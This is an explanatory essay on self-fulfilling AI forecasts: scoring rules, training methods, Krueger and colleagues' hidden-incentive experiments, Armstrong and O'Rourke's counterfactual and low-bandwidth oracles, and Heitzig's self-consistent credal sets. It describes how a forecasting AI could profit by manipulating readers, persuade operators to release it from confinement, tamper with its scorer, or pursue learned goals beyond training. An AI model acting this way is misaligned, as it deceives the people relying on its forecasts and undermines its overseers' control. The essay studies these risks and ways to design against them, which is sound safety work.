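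An AI with only one honest forecast available may still score better by being dishonest. When several honest forecasts are available, an ordinary scoring rule can't remove the AI's preference among them. Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating a forecast's inaccuracy from repeated outcomes of the same forecast and scoring only that inaccuracy, but repeated outcomes are rarely available for a bank. Asking the AI what would follow from each possible action can make the right answer independent of its forecast, but it also gives the AI a new reason to misreport the results of actions that nobody will take.

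With K = 100, the exponential rule keeps the forecast within about one percentage point of the truth in the bank-run example. Under this rule, honest forecasts score higher when a run is more likely, so the best forecast is about 91.5%, and the chance of a run is then 91%. Swapping "run" and "no run" in the formula gives a rule that is just as strict about accuracy, but its best forecast is about 9.4%, and the chance of a run is then just under 10%. Honesty and harmlessness are therefore separate requirements for a scoring rule, and in this example harmlessness depends on which outcome the designer happened to label as the event.

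## Does ordinary training reward a system for changing its own data?

Under an ordinary scoring rule, the newspaper's AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. Training will teach an AI to do this only if the training method compares forecasts by the scores they earn after readers have reacted. Some methods do, while others compare forecasts on data that are already fixed.

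### Fitting the data and shifting the data

Most training works by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss shows how the loss changes as each parameter changes, and each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient of performative risk into two terms. Let L(θ, φ) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ brings about. The performative risk is then L(θ, θ), and its gradient is

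∇PR(θ) = ∇₁L(θ, θ) + ∇₂L(θ, θ).

The fitting term, ∇₁L, shows what happens if the model changes and the data stay fixed. The shifting term, ∇₂L, shows what happens if the data change and the model stays fixed. With z drawn from D(θ), they are

∇₁L = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] and ∇₂L = E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log P_θ(z)],

where P_θ(z) is the probability of case z when model θ is deployed. Following the shifting term makes cases with a low loss more common.

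For the coin that leans towards its forecast, the fitting term is zero at the stable forecast of 75%. The loss there is 0.0625 for heads and 0.5625 for tails, and each unit of θ adds 0.2 to the chance of heads, so the shifting term is 0.2 × (0.0625 − 0.5625) = −0.1. A method that follows only the fitting term stops at 75%, while one that follows both terms continues to 83%, where they are 0.133 and −0.133 and cancel.

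Supervised learning, which fits a model to recorded cases with known answers, follows only the fitting term. The records stay the same whichever model the training tries, so the calculation leaves out the model's effect on future records. Izzo and colleagues point out that this remains true when the developer keeps collecting new data and either refits the model completely each time or takes one small gradient step per batch.

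Leaving out the shifting term prevents training from rewarding influence, but it can worsen the score, as it does for the coin. Developers who want to include the term have to estimate it. Izzo and colleagues do this by comparing data from recent deployments, which requires at least as many past comparisons as the model has parameters, and an assumption about the general form of the distribution. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a method that deploys slightly altered copies of the model and measures how the data change. A developer fitting a model to a log file would have to add either method deliberately.

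Some language models now produce part of their own training data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats these "self-evolving" systems as a performative loop, because the current model influences which examples its successor is trained on. Repeated gradient descent in such a loop still treats each batch as fixed, so it searches for a stable solution.

### When the score arrives after the reaction

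Reinforcement learning can include the shifting term without anyone estimating it. Suppose that a system announces forecast a with probability π_θ(a), waits for the outcome and receives a score S. A standard method called REINFORCE then moves the parameters in the direction

S × ∇log π_θ(a).

This makes high-scoring announcements more likely, and on average the steps follow the gradient of the expected score. If readers react before the outcome is settled, S already includes the effect of their reaction. Training then favours the performatively optimal forecast over the stable one, even if neither the developer nor the system has a model of how readers behave.

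How easily training finds that forecast depends on how much better it scores. For the coin, the average losses of the 75% and 83% forecasts differ by only 0.004, while the loss on a single toss typically varies by 0.2 to 0.3, so it would take about 30,000 tosses under each forecast to tell them apart reliably. But in the earlier example where a forecast of 100% outscored the honest 60%, the gap was 0.4 points on the quadratic score, and a few trials would be enough to detect it.

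The training reward leaves out some reactions to a system's policy. If pedestrians learn that self-driving cars always brake, they may step into the road more often. The reward for braking on one occasion doesn't include this change, because the change depends on the cars' general policy and affects later trips. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the pedestrians' current behaviour as part of a fixed environment, so it omits this part of the shifting term. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example in which always taking one action is stable, but a policy that takes another action a quarter of the time can earn more once the environment has responded.

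### Language models trained to forecast

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast real events, with proper scoring rules as the reward. Forecasts are scored against what happened, but this doesn't reward influence because the training questions are about events that were already settled, which the model's forecasts can't affect.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Its model forecasts each event as of several past dates and can search only news that had appeared by each date. On one test set, training raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5% and reduced the Brier score, a form of squared error, from 0.731 to 0.626. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions and a live web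 search that filters out later information. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also hid later information from its model, and training improved the model's Brier score by 27%.

In this kind of training the reaction function is flat, so the shifting term is zero and the honest forecast has the best expected score. The improvements therefore come from finding and using evidence better. No published experiment appears to have tested whether these models would exaggerate if people read their forecasts and acted on them.

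Ye and colleagues did find another way for the standard to depend on the policy, even though the events can't react. A common training method called GRPO samples several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average. The usual version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that this changes which forecast the training aims for. Leaving out a small constant, the target probability of outcome k becomes proportional to

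q(k) / σ(k),

where q(k) is the true probability and σ(k) is how much the sampled forecasts' scores would vary if k happened.

Suppose an event is 80% likely and the sampled forecasts cluster around 80%. With squared error, small differences between these forecasts change the score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores removes that difference, so the cases where the event doesn't happen count for too little. The forecast that training favours then becomes 94%. Once the forecasts cluster around 94%, it becomes 98%, and it keeps moving towards certainty. Ye and colleagues therefore left out the division. When they put it back, the model's probabilities got worse, but its top choices were about as accurate as before.

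### Traders who move the price they bet on

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) also tested its forecasters as traders, using simulated bets on Polymarket. The best one made $52, but the simulated bets couldn't move any price. Human traders show what can happen when bets are real and people can influence the result.

In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The rise was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even odds, where a small push is most likely to change the result. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds,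 which suggests that the trades didn't reflect new information about Bitcoin.

Dai and colleagues then looked at the windows with the most unusual late trading. When a late push went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators based on their profits, without observing their intentions. These accounts made $8.2 million in these windows over two months.

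In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price a sixth as much. The accounts that the same method flagged in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in that period and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers selected these accounts for their high profits. But the surges in late trading also largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed results more often than in normal windows. The new rule kept the reward for being right the same but reduced how much a trader could influence the outcome.

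### Selection, search and generalisation

A developer can reward influence even if every model learns only from logged data. Suppose a company deploys several models, measures each one on the cases that follow its deployment, and keeps the best. Each measurement estimates a model's performative risk, which includes the model's effect on the data. Given coin forecasters that announce 70%, 75% and 83%, the company would keep the one that announces 83%. Hudson lists this kind of selection, including competition between firms, among the ways a system could learn to influence outcomes without a gradient that rewards doing so.

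Measured performance can also mislead the company about how well a model will do elsewhere. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study models whose predictions affect the people in the sample, the wider population, or both. In their worst case, an app's existing users change to fit its predictions, while the wider population changes in ways that make them less accurate. A company that selects models by their accuracy on existing users could therefore choose one that fails with new users.

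Hudson also considers systems that search over possible answers. A forecaster might consider 10%, 60% and 90% as probabilities of a bank run, estimate the score each would earn once published, and announce the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates account for readers' reactions, the search favours answers that raise their scores by influencing readers, regardless of how the system learned to make the estimates. Hudson notes that developers could design such a search deliberately, or a model could learn to carry one out internally.

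A developer also can't tell from a perfect record on past events whether a system reports its best estimate or whichever answer it expects to score best. Under a proper scoring rule, both kinds of system give the same answers to settled questions, so they earn the same rewards in training. They differ only after deployment, when an answer can change the event it predicts.

### An experiment on hidden incentives

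In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether the choice of learning algorithm could lead a system to follow an incentive that its designers didn't intend it to follow. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is "hidden" if the algorithm wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" otherwise.

In their first test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. A larger error now can therefore lead to a smaller one later.

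In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximise only the current reward, so an agent passes the test by defecting.

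With ordinary gradient-based training, the learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations trained this way often failed. The loss and the rewards had not changed, but learners that had improved their own later circumstances were now more likely to be copied.

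Selection after every step also caused failures, although it happened before cooperating could raise an agent's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so tends to have a higher current reward. The same correlation could mislead an agent without any selection among learners. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it was supposed to consider only the current reward.

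They also simulated a news site that learns to predict which articles users will click. Seeing an article on a topic makes users more interested in that topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole audience. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60%, they caused less, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

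The researchers built the audience's reactions into the simulation, so some change was certain under any recommender. The experiment shows that selection can increase that change, but not how large the effect would be on a real site.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which moves learners between copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in selection. This reduced failures in the two simple tests almost to the level of ordinary training, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

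### How people respond to predictions

An incentive to influence people matters only if predictions can change what people do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this by having people play Newcomb's problem for real money. Participants could take a closed box that held $3 or nothing, either alone or together with a certain $1. In the first study, 41% gave up the certain dollar when told that an "AI system" had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the box's contents.

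In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. The system always predicted that one group would take one box and that the other would take two. No algorithm was making these predictions, but the share that were correct rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their choices. Nearly all of the change came from the group predicted to take both boxes. Anyone in that group who took only the closed box found it empty, so some may simply have learned to take the dollar. The study can't separate this learning from belief in the AI because it had no comparison group whose closed box was empty for other reasons. Either way, the prediction changed people's situation, and their response made it more accurate. In another study, which described similar choices in everyday settings, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect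 than AI predictions.

Predictions have much more serious consequences in intensive care, where deaths after doctors withdraw life support seem to confirm the prognosis that led them to withdraw it. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review the deaths of 1,431 cardiac-arrest patients at one centre. Most had died after withdrawal of life support, and the rest from organ failure or another arrest. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if full treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, and every expert reviewing the case did so in 15.9%. These are opinions, since nobody can observe what would have happened, and most of the estimates were very low. The experts reviewing a case all put the chance at 5% or more for only 70 patients.

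Training a model on these records would use only the fitting term and would not reward the model for causing deaths. But if the model learned that some clinical sign always precedes death, and doctors withdrew treatment because of its warnings, the new records would confirm the pattern, and its predictions could remain stable even as they led to avoidable deaths.

Patients who stay on life support provide a better test of the signs themselves. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 people in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. No patient with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. Self-fulfilling prognoses are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that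 combined signs predict so well, although the study can't rule out some bias because doctors and families knew the test results.

Single signs were less reliable. Of 29 patients who later had a good outcome and whose eye reflexes doctors tested in the first week, five showed none. If doctors had withdrawn life support because of that sign, all five would probably have died, and their deaths would have counted as evidence that the sign was accurate.

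## What if forecasts are scored only when nobody reads them?

The German coma study could test warning signs because doctors had kept the patients alive whatever the signs showed. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed creating such cases on purpose. Operators of its "counterfactual oracle" occasionally hide an answer from everyone and score only those hidden answers.

### How an erased answer earns its score

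1. The operators ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle outputs an answer o.
2. With a small probability, the system erases the answer, which means that no person will ever see it.
3. If it erases the answer, an automated system keeps a private copy, waits until F is known and pays the oracle a proper score S(F, o).
4. If it doesn't, the oracle gets zero and the operators switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.

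Let E be the event of an erasure, and let I_E equal 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

and its expected value is P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]. The oracle has no influence over P(E). Nobody reads an erased answer, so the answer can't change F either:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o.

The reference distribution no longer depends on the forecast, so a proper score rewards honest forecasts. The best forecast is E(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the forecast. For the coin that leans towards its forecast, this is 70%, the coin's natural bias. The forecaster no longer gains by announcing 83%, because an erased forecast doesn't affect the coin.

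Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release the oracle from confinement. Such an answer gains the oracle nothing here, because nobody is persuaded if the system erases it, and the oracle has already received a reward of zero if people read it. The argument requires that the oracle can't tamper with the automated scorer.

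They also trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would have earned 6, the network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The only prediction that would be correct after publication is 10.5.

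### Limiting the answers instead

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list of answers that the operators consider harmless. An oracle that can output only "yes" or "no" has little chance of persuading anyone to release it.

This design limits what the oracle can do with its influence but still rewards the oracle for using it. If the oracle chooses from a list of companies and is scored on how well the chosen company's shares perform, it may do best by naming a company whose shares will rise because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers.

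The score can be a human judgement. In *Contest*, a call for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong (2019) imagines a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder supports the team the oracle names and another team picked at random. The oracle is rewarded if its team has done better after a year.

### Four designs on one problem

Armstrong also compared four designs on a toy problem. The oracle announces a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome varies around an average that depends on the announcement. The loss is squared error, so, as with the coin, it combines the forecast's inaccuracy with the outcome's randomness.

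Two forecasts, −2 and 4, are correct on average once announced. Announcing −2 has a loss of 1, while announcing 4 has a loss of 16 because the outcome becomes much more variable. Announcing −2.5 leads to an outcome of exactly −3, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but its loss is only 0.25. Armstrong also included a tiny region of zero loss around 2.5 to represent answers that score perfectly by tricking people or hacking the system.

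| Design | Forecast it settles on | Average outcome once published | Expected loss once published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in 31% | 4 or −8 | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth, 11 options | −2 or −3, about equally often | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth, 101 options | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The oracle that ignores its influence announces the average of all past outcomes. Its forecasts drift to 4 if they start above −2, but if they start below −2, the outcomes are lower than the forecasts and pull the average down until the forecasts reach the lowest permitted value. This oracle ends up with the largest losses in the table, even though it never tries to influence anything.

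The low-bandwidth oracle tries each whole number from −5 to 5 and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. Forecasts of −2 and −3 tie, although only −2 is accurate. The high-bandwidth oracle does the same in steps of 0.1. Its list includes −2.5, but also the cheat at 2.5, which has the lowest average loss. The longer list therefore improves the oracle's score but makes it unsafe.

The counterfactual oracle learns only from the one turn in ten when the system replaces its forecast with 0 before the world can react. Outcomes on those turns average 1, so the oracle forecasts 1. Neither the cheat at 2.5 nor the two fixed points affects its forecast. But publishing the forecast moves the average outcome to 2, so readers who take it at face value will be wrong by 1 on average.

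### Predicting a sequence with a marker for erasure

The idea doesn't need a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, applies it to a system that only predicts the next observation from the history so far. Whenever the operators erase a prediction, they add a marker e to the history. The system always predicts the next observation as if the history ended in e, even when people will read the result. If no information leaks, any two predictions p and p′ satisfy

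P(next observation | history, e, p) = P(next observation | history, e, p′).

Without the marker, the same system gives a forecast that accounts for readers' reactions. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much an answer could change the outcome, so operators could use it as a warning before they publish.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. The system keeps learning while in use, from a random sample of the questions people ask, and the correct answers come from a process it can't affect. Because it can't predict which questions will be in the sample, its performance on the sample is a fair guide to its performance on the other questions. Performance on old training records may not be, if the world has changed since they were collected.

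### A forecast for a world that no longer exists

Heitzig objects that the forecast assumes nobody reads it, which is false by the time anyone uses it. People who ask an oracle a question intend to read the answer, so they were never going to be in the world the answer describes.

How much this matters depends on what the reader of the forecast wants to know. Suppose the health agency that vaccinates everyone when the forecast chance of an outbreak reaches 50% does nothing without a forecast. The counterfactual oracle announces 100%, the agency vaccinates, and no outbreak follows. The forecast was as wrong as it could be about what happened, but it was right about what would have happened if the agency had done nothing, which is what the agency needed to know. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs to know what other depositors will do after seeing the forecast, and the oracle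 predicts only what happens when nobody sees it.

One reply is to ask a different hypothetical question: how likely would an event be if the system output a particular forecast, q? *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned system that would model the world without having goals of its own. In training, its developers would ask this question for many values of q. The answers give the reaction function, which maps each q to the event's probability, and estimating one point on it accurately gives the system no reason to prefer another point. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this formally. It treats a published forecast as an intervention and keeps the forecast's consequences out of the training run that produced the model, though developers may record them as data for a later run.

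This describes the right world, but it leaves two problems. Something outside the predictor still has to choose which self-consistent forecast to publish, though Heitzig would avoid that choice by reporting a set of values. The curve is also hard to learn. If a newspaper publishes a 10% chance of a bank run, nobody finds out what a forecast of 90% would have done. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating such hypotheticals accurately is an open problem. Erasure estimates only one point on the curve, but that estimate can be checked against real outcomes.

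### The cost of erasing answers

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out that learning only from hidden answers is slow and sacrifices the benefit of those answers. An oracle that answers one question a week and has a tenth of its answers erased gets about five scores a year, and each arrives only when the outcome is known. If an erased answer would have warned the health agency of an outbreak it could prevent, the outbreak happens.

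Developers could reduce the number of erasures by first training on settled questions, as the groups that trained forecasters on Polymarket did, and then using erasures to keep the system up to date. But a good record on settled questions doesn't show what the system will do once people read its answers.

Usable scores are even rarer when a complex question depends on smaller ones. In the discussion of Armstrong's contest, Evan Hubinger proposed training an oracle to match the answer a person would give with the oracle's help on smaller questions. To remove every opportunity for influence, the operators would have to erase the smaller answers too. If each answer has a 10% chance of being erased, a main question with five smaller ones produces a usable score once in a million attempts. Hubinger suggested raising the chance of erasure at each level, or increasing the reward for scores that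 depend on many erasures. Either change concentrates the reward on cases with no influence, but some reward for influence remains.

### Other oracles and later questions

An operator who loses an important answer will want to ask again, which undermines the design. If people read a second oracle's answer to the same question, the first oracle no longer scores best by forecasting a world without forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking another oracle after an erasure. Hudson and Treutlein add that rephrasing the question can leak the hidden answer in the same way.

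Two companies with separate oracles can have this problem even if both follow the rule. Suppose both oracles forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6, and that either forecast, if it is the only one people read, changes the profit as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people still read the second's, so the first should predict the profit that follows from the second's forecast. If the second forecasts 6, the first should forecast 7.8. The second should then forecast 8.88, and the two approach 10.5, the forecast that remains correct when people read it. The oracles therefore reach a fixed point together, even though each is scored only on answers that nobody read. If there are several fixed points, the design no longer determines which one they reach.

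The two companies could prevent this by erasing both answers at the same time, but rivals would have to agree on a schedule. Even then, identical oracles may cause problems if the companies erase only some answers. An oracle that reasons by Jeffrey's rule could treat its own hidden answer as evidence of what its copy will announce. It would then favour answers that make the outcome predictable when the copy announces them, even though its own answer has no effect.

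The proof leaves a similar gap over time, because it covers one question, but an answer that people read today can change the world in which the oracle is scored tomorrow. An oracle that maximises its total score might announce a bank run today to make tomorrow's questions about the bank easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by requiring that each answer be judged only on its own score. Training on one erased answer at a time meets that requirement, but selecting the oracle with the best long-run record does not. That kind of selection led Krueger and colleagues' learners to sacrifice immediate reward for easier conditions later.

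Low-bandwidth oracles need the same separation. If a five-bit message is harmless but a ten-bit message might not be, two oracles that each supply five bits of an answer could together produce a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow splitting an answer this way only if the operators can check and score the first half before asking for the second.

### What the training actually produces

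All of these arguments concern which answers earn the highest score. In the contest discussion, Paul Christiano objected that this does not establish how a trained model will behave. A model could still manipulate even if manipulation earns no reward, so predicting its behaviour also requires asking which models the training method would select.

Wei Dai argues that a model that tries to match the correct answer and one that tries to make the scoring machine record a low loss behave identically as long as neither can interfere with the machine. Training therefore can't separate them, but only the second would tamper with the machine given the chance. Hubinger expected that in most models with learned goals, those goals would extend beyond the cases where the forecast is erased unread.

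Bengio and colleagues answer with an argument about rarity. A predictor that causes serious harm, they argue, would have to make many coordinated errors, and few of the possible predictors at any given level of accuracy do so. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any such level before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

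If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because their training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. But they specify requirements for a system instead of measuring a finished one, so both values rest on argument. C would be large if a model learned a goal as a by-product of becoming accurate, which is the possibility Hubinger had in mind.

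LawZero's design also uses the unread case as a safety check. *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that estimates the chance of harm if it releases an answer and if it releases nothing, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. This avoids Heitzig's objection because the comparison includes the case where people read the answer. The check is only as reliable as the predictor that makes both estimates.

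### Questions that suit the design

Counterfactual scoring works best when reading the forecast doesn't change the outcome, as with the path of a comet. The forecast is then equally accurate whether or not anyone reads it, and because only unread forecasts are scored, the forecaster still gets no reward for hiding messages to the reader. Counterfactual scoring also suits warnings, where people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, provided they can tolerate a few warnings going unread.

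Operators can widen the range of questions an oracle can usefully answer by committing in advance to what they will do after an erasure. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased. In Wei Dai's entry to the contest, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on a research forum if nobody sees its answer, so researchers can read their future work early. After an erasure, they write the posts themselves and an automated system compares them with the prediction.

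Forecasting long texts brings back a danger that forecasting a single number mostly avoids. Other participants pointed out that a hostile AI might arise during the period being forecast and write some of the posts. An accurate oracle would then show that AI's messages to people in the present. Forecasting a shorter period reduces this risk, as does using a forum that outsiders can't post to.

For bank runs, share prices and close elections, the public's reaction is a large part of what people want to predict. A regulator can use a counterfactual oracle to estimate how fragile a bank is before any announcement, but a newspaper can't use the oracle to predict what will happen after it publishes that estimate.

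## Who chooses among several self-fulfilling answers?

A counterfactual oracle has one right answer because it forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer, but a forecast that must stay correct after people read it can have several. In Heitzig's example, investors see an AI's forecast of a founder's chance of success, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number correct. Since all three forecasts would be accurate, accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another, but the company will probably fail if the AI announces 10% and probably succeed if it announces 90%. Heitzig therefore treats choosing a forecast as an act, even if the system only answers questions.

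When several honest forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, proper scoring rules give the best score to the one that makes the event most predictable, which is a bad reason to choose it. A designer can instead let the starting point of training determine the answer, report a range to avoid choosing, or write a rule for choosing.

### Leaving it to the starting point

Heitzig gives the founder's chance of success after a single forecast p as

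g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

Suppose a forecaster starts at 40% and then repeatedly announces the chance that resulted from the last announcement. The forecasts run 40%, 31%, 23%, 17%, 14% and approach 10%. They approach 10% from any start below 80% and 90% from any start above it.

Retraining works this way. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that it could be safer than maximising a score because no step rewards the system for preferring one honest forecast to another. In a related result, they prove that the equilibrium price in a prediction market is close to an honest forecast if each trader has little weight, but the result does not determine which one.

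This removes the motive for making the company fail, but the company may still fail. A forecaster that starts at 79% ends up announcing 10%, while one that starts at 81% ends up announcing 90%. That two-point difference might come from how a developer rounded an industry average. A developer who knows the curve could also choose the starting value to steer the company toward failure or survival.

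The motive can return if a developer trains from several starting points and keeps the model with the best score. Here the two stable forecasts, 10% and 90%, score the same because they are equally far from 50%. If the upper forecast were 80%, its quadratic score would be 0.68 and the 10% forecast's would be 0.82, so the developer would keep the pessimistic model.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a system only where there is a single honest forecast and that forecast is desirable. To check this, the client would need to know the reaction function, which in their model only the forecaster knows.

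### A set that no reader can falsify

Heitzig accepts that the oracle has influence, since people consult oracles to act on the answers, but tries to remove its choice among self-fulfilling answers. The oracle reports a credal set, a set of probabilities it considers admissible, such as "10% to 40%".

Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. If C contains a single number p, f(C) is the g(p) above. If C is empty, the oracle has declined to answer, and f(∅) is the no-information baseline, which is 40% in the example.

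Requiring only that f(C) lie in C would still leave the oracle to choose. The sets {10%} and {90%} both pass that test and have no members in common, so there is no smallest passing set. The range from 0% to 100% also always passes. The test also doesn't account for what readers do with a range. A founder who hears "10% to 90%" may settle on 60% and act on that.

Heitzig therefore calls a set strongly self-consistent if

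C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here C′ stands for any part of C that a reader might adopt as the answer, including all of it or none of it. Whichever part the reader acts on, the resulting probability lies in C, and every probability in C results from at least one of these readings. The set {90%} now fails, because a reader who takes nothing from the answer brings about 40%, which is not in the set.

F(C) denotes the right-hand side of the equation. Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set keeps all its old subsets. This makes F monotone however people react, even if their reactions change abruptly. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees a smallest solution. The theorem applies to any complete lattice, which is an ordered collection where every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. For sets of probabilities ordered by inclusion, these bounds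 are the intersection and the union.

1. Consider every set C with F(C) ⊆ C, so that no reading of C leads outside it. There is at least one, the range from 0% to 100%.
2. Let M be the intersection of all these sets. M lies inside each of them, so F(M) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C for every such C. F(M) therefore lies inside M.
3. Applying F again gives F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M), so F(M) is itself one of the sets in step 1. M is their intersection, so M lies inside F(M), and the two are equal.

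Every other solution is also one of the sets in step 1, so it contains M. M is therefore the only smallest solution, which leaves the oracle nothing to choose. Brouwer's theorem guaranteed that a correct forecast exists but gave no reason to prefer one over another. If the forecast has no effect on the event, M is a single ordinary probability.

The method works even when no single forecast would stay accurate once someone acted on it. For the health agency with the 50% threshold, an outbreak is certain without a forecast, so the set must contain 100%. Acting on 100% prevents the outbreak, so the set must also contain 0%. The smallest possible set, {0%, 100%}, is correct, but the agency learns from it only that the outcome depends on its own actions.

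### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The oracle can build the smallest set by starting with the baseline, adding the reactions to every subset of what it has so far, and repeating. It must also include any limit that the numbers approach. Otherwise the founder's set would contain 40%, 31%, 23% and so on, but might omit 10%, the forecast they approach.

In Heitzig's simulation, the founder reacts to the midpoint m of a range, and its width w pulls the chance of success towards the baseline:

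f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The smallest set came out ragged. It covered everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points above that.

The result is tidier if the answer must be an interval. Suppose that g is continuous and never decreases, and that announcing a range never produces a chance that none of its members would produce if announced alone. Let a be the baseline, and let p* be the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent interval runs from a to p*. Any self-consistent interval must contain a, and therefore every later member of the sequence and its limit. The interval from a to p* is itself self-consistent because g maps every point in it to a point in it.

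The founder's interval runs from 10% to 40%. The formula above gives this interval even though the simulated founder doesn't meet the condition on ranges. If the oracle works in whole percentage points, it has to check 5,151 intervals instead of about 10³⁰ sets. When the theorem's conditions hold, it only has to follow one sequence of numbers.

Stopping at the nearest stable forecast would be simpler but can give a false answer. If the baseline were 60%, the nearest stable forecast would be 90%, although repeated querying leads down to 10%. If the oracle announced "60% to 90%" and the founder settled on 60%, the chance of success would be 54%, outside the announced range.

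Unlike the exponential scoring rule, Heitzig's rule also gives equivalent answers if someone relabels success as failure.

### What the range costs

When the simulated founder hears "10% to 40%", the formula gives a 22% chance of success. The oracle can calculate this number but can't announce it instead of the range, because announcing 22% alone would lower the chance to 17%. A founder who wants one number for a business plan has to choose one, and that choice affects the result.

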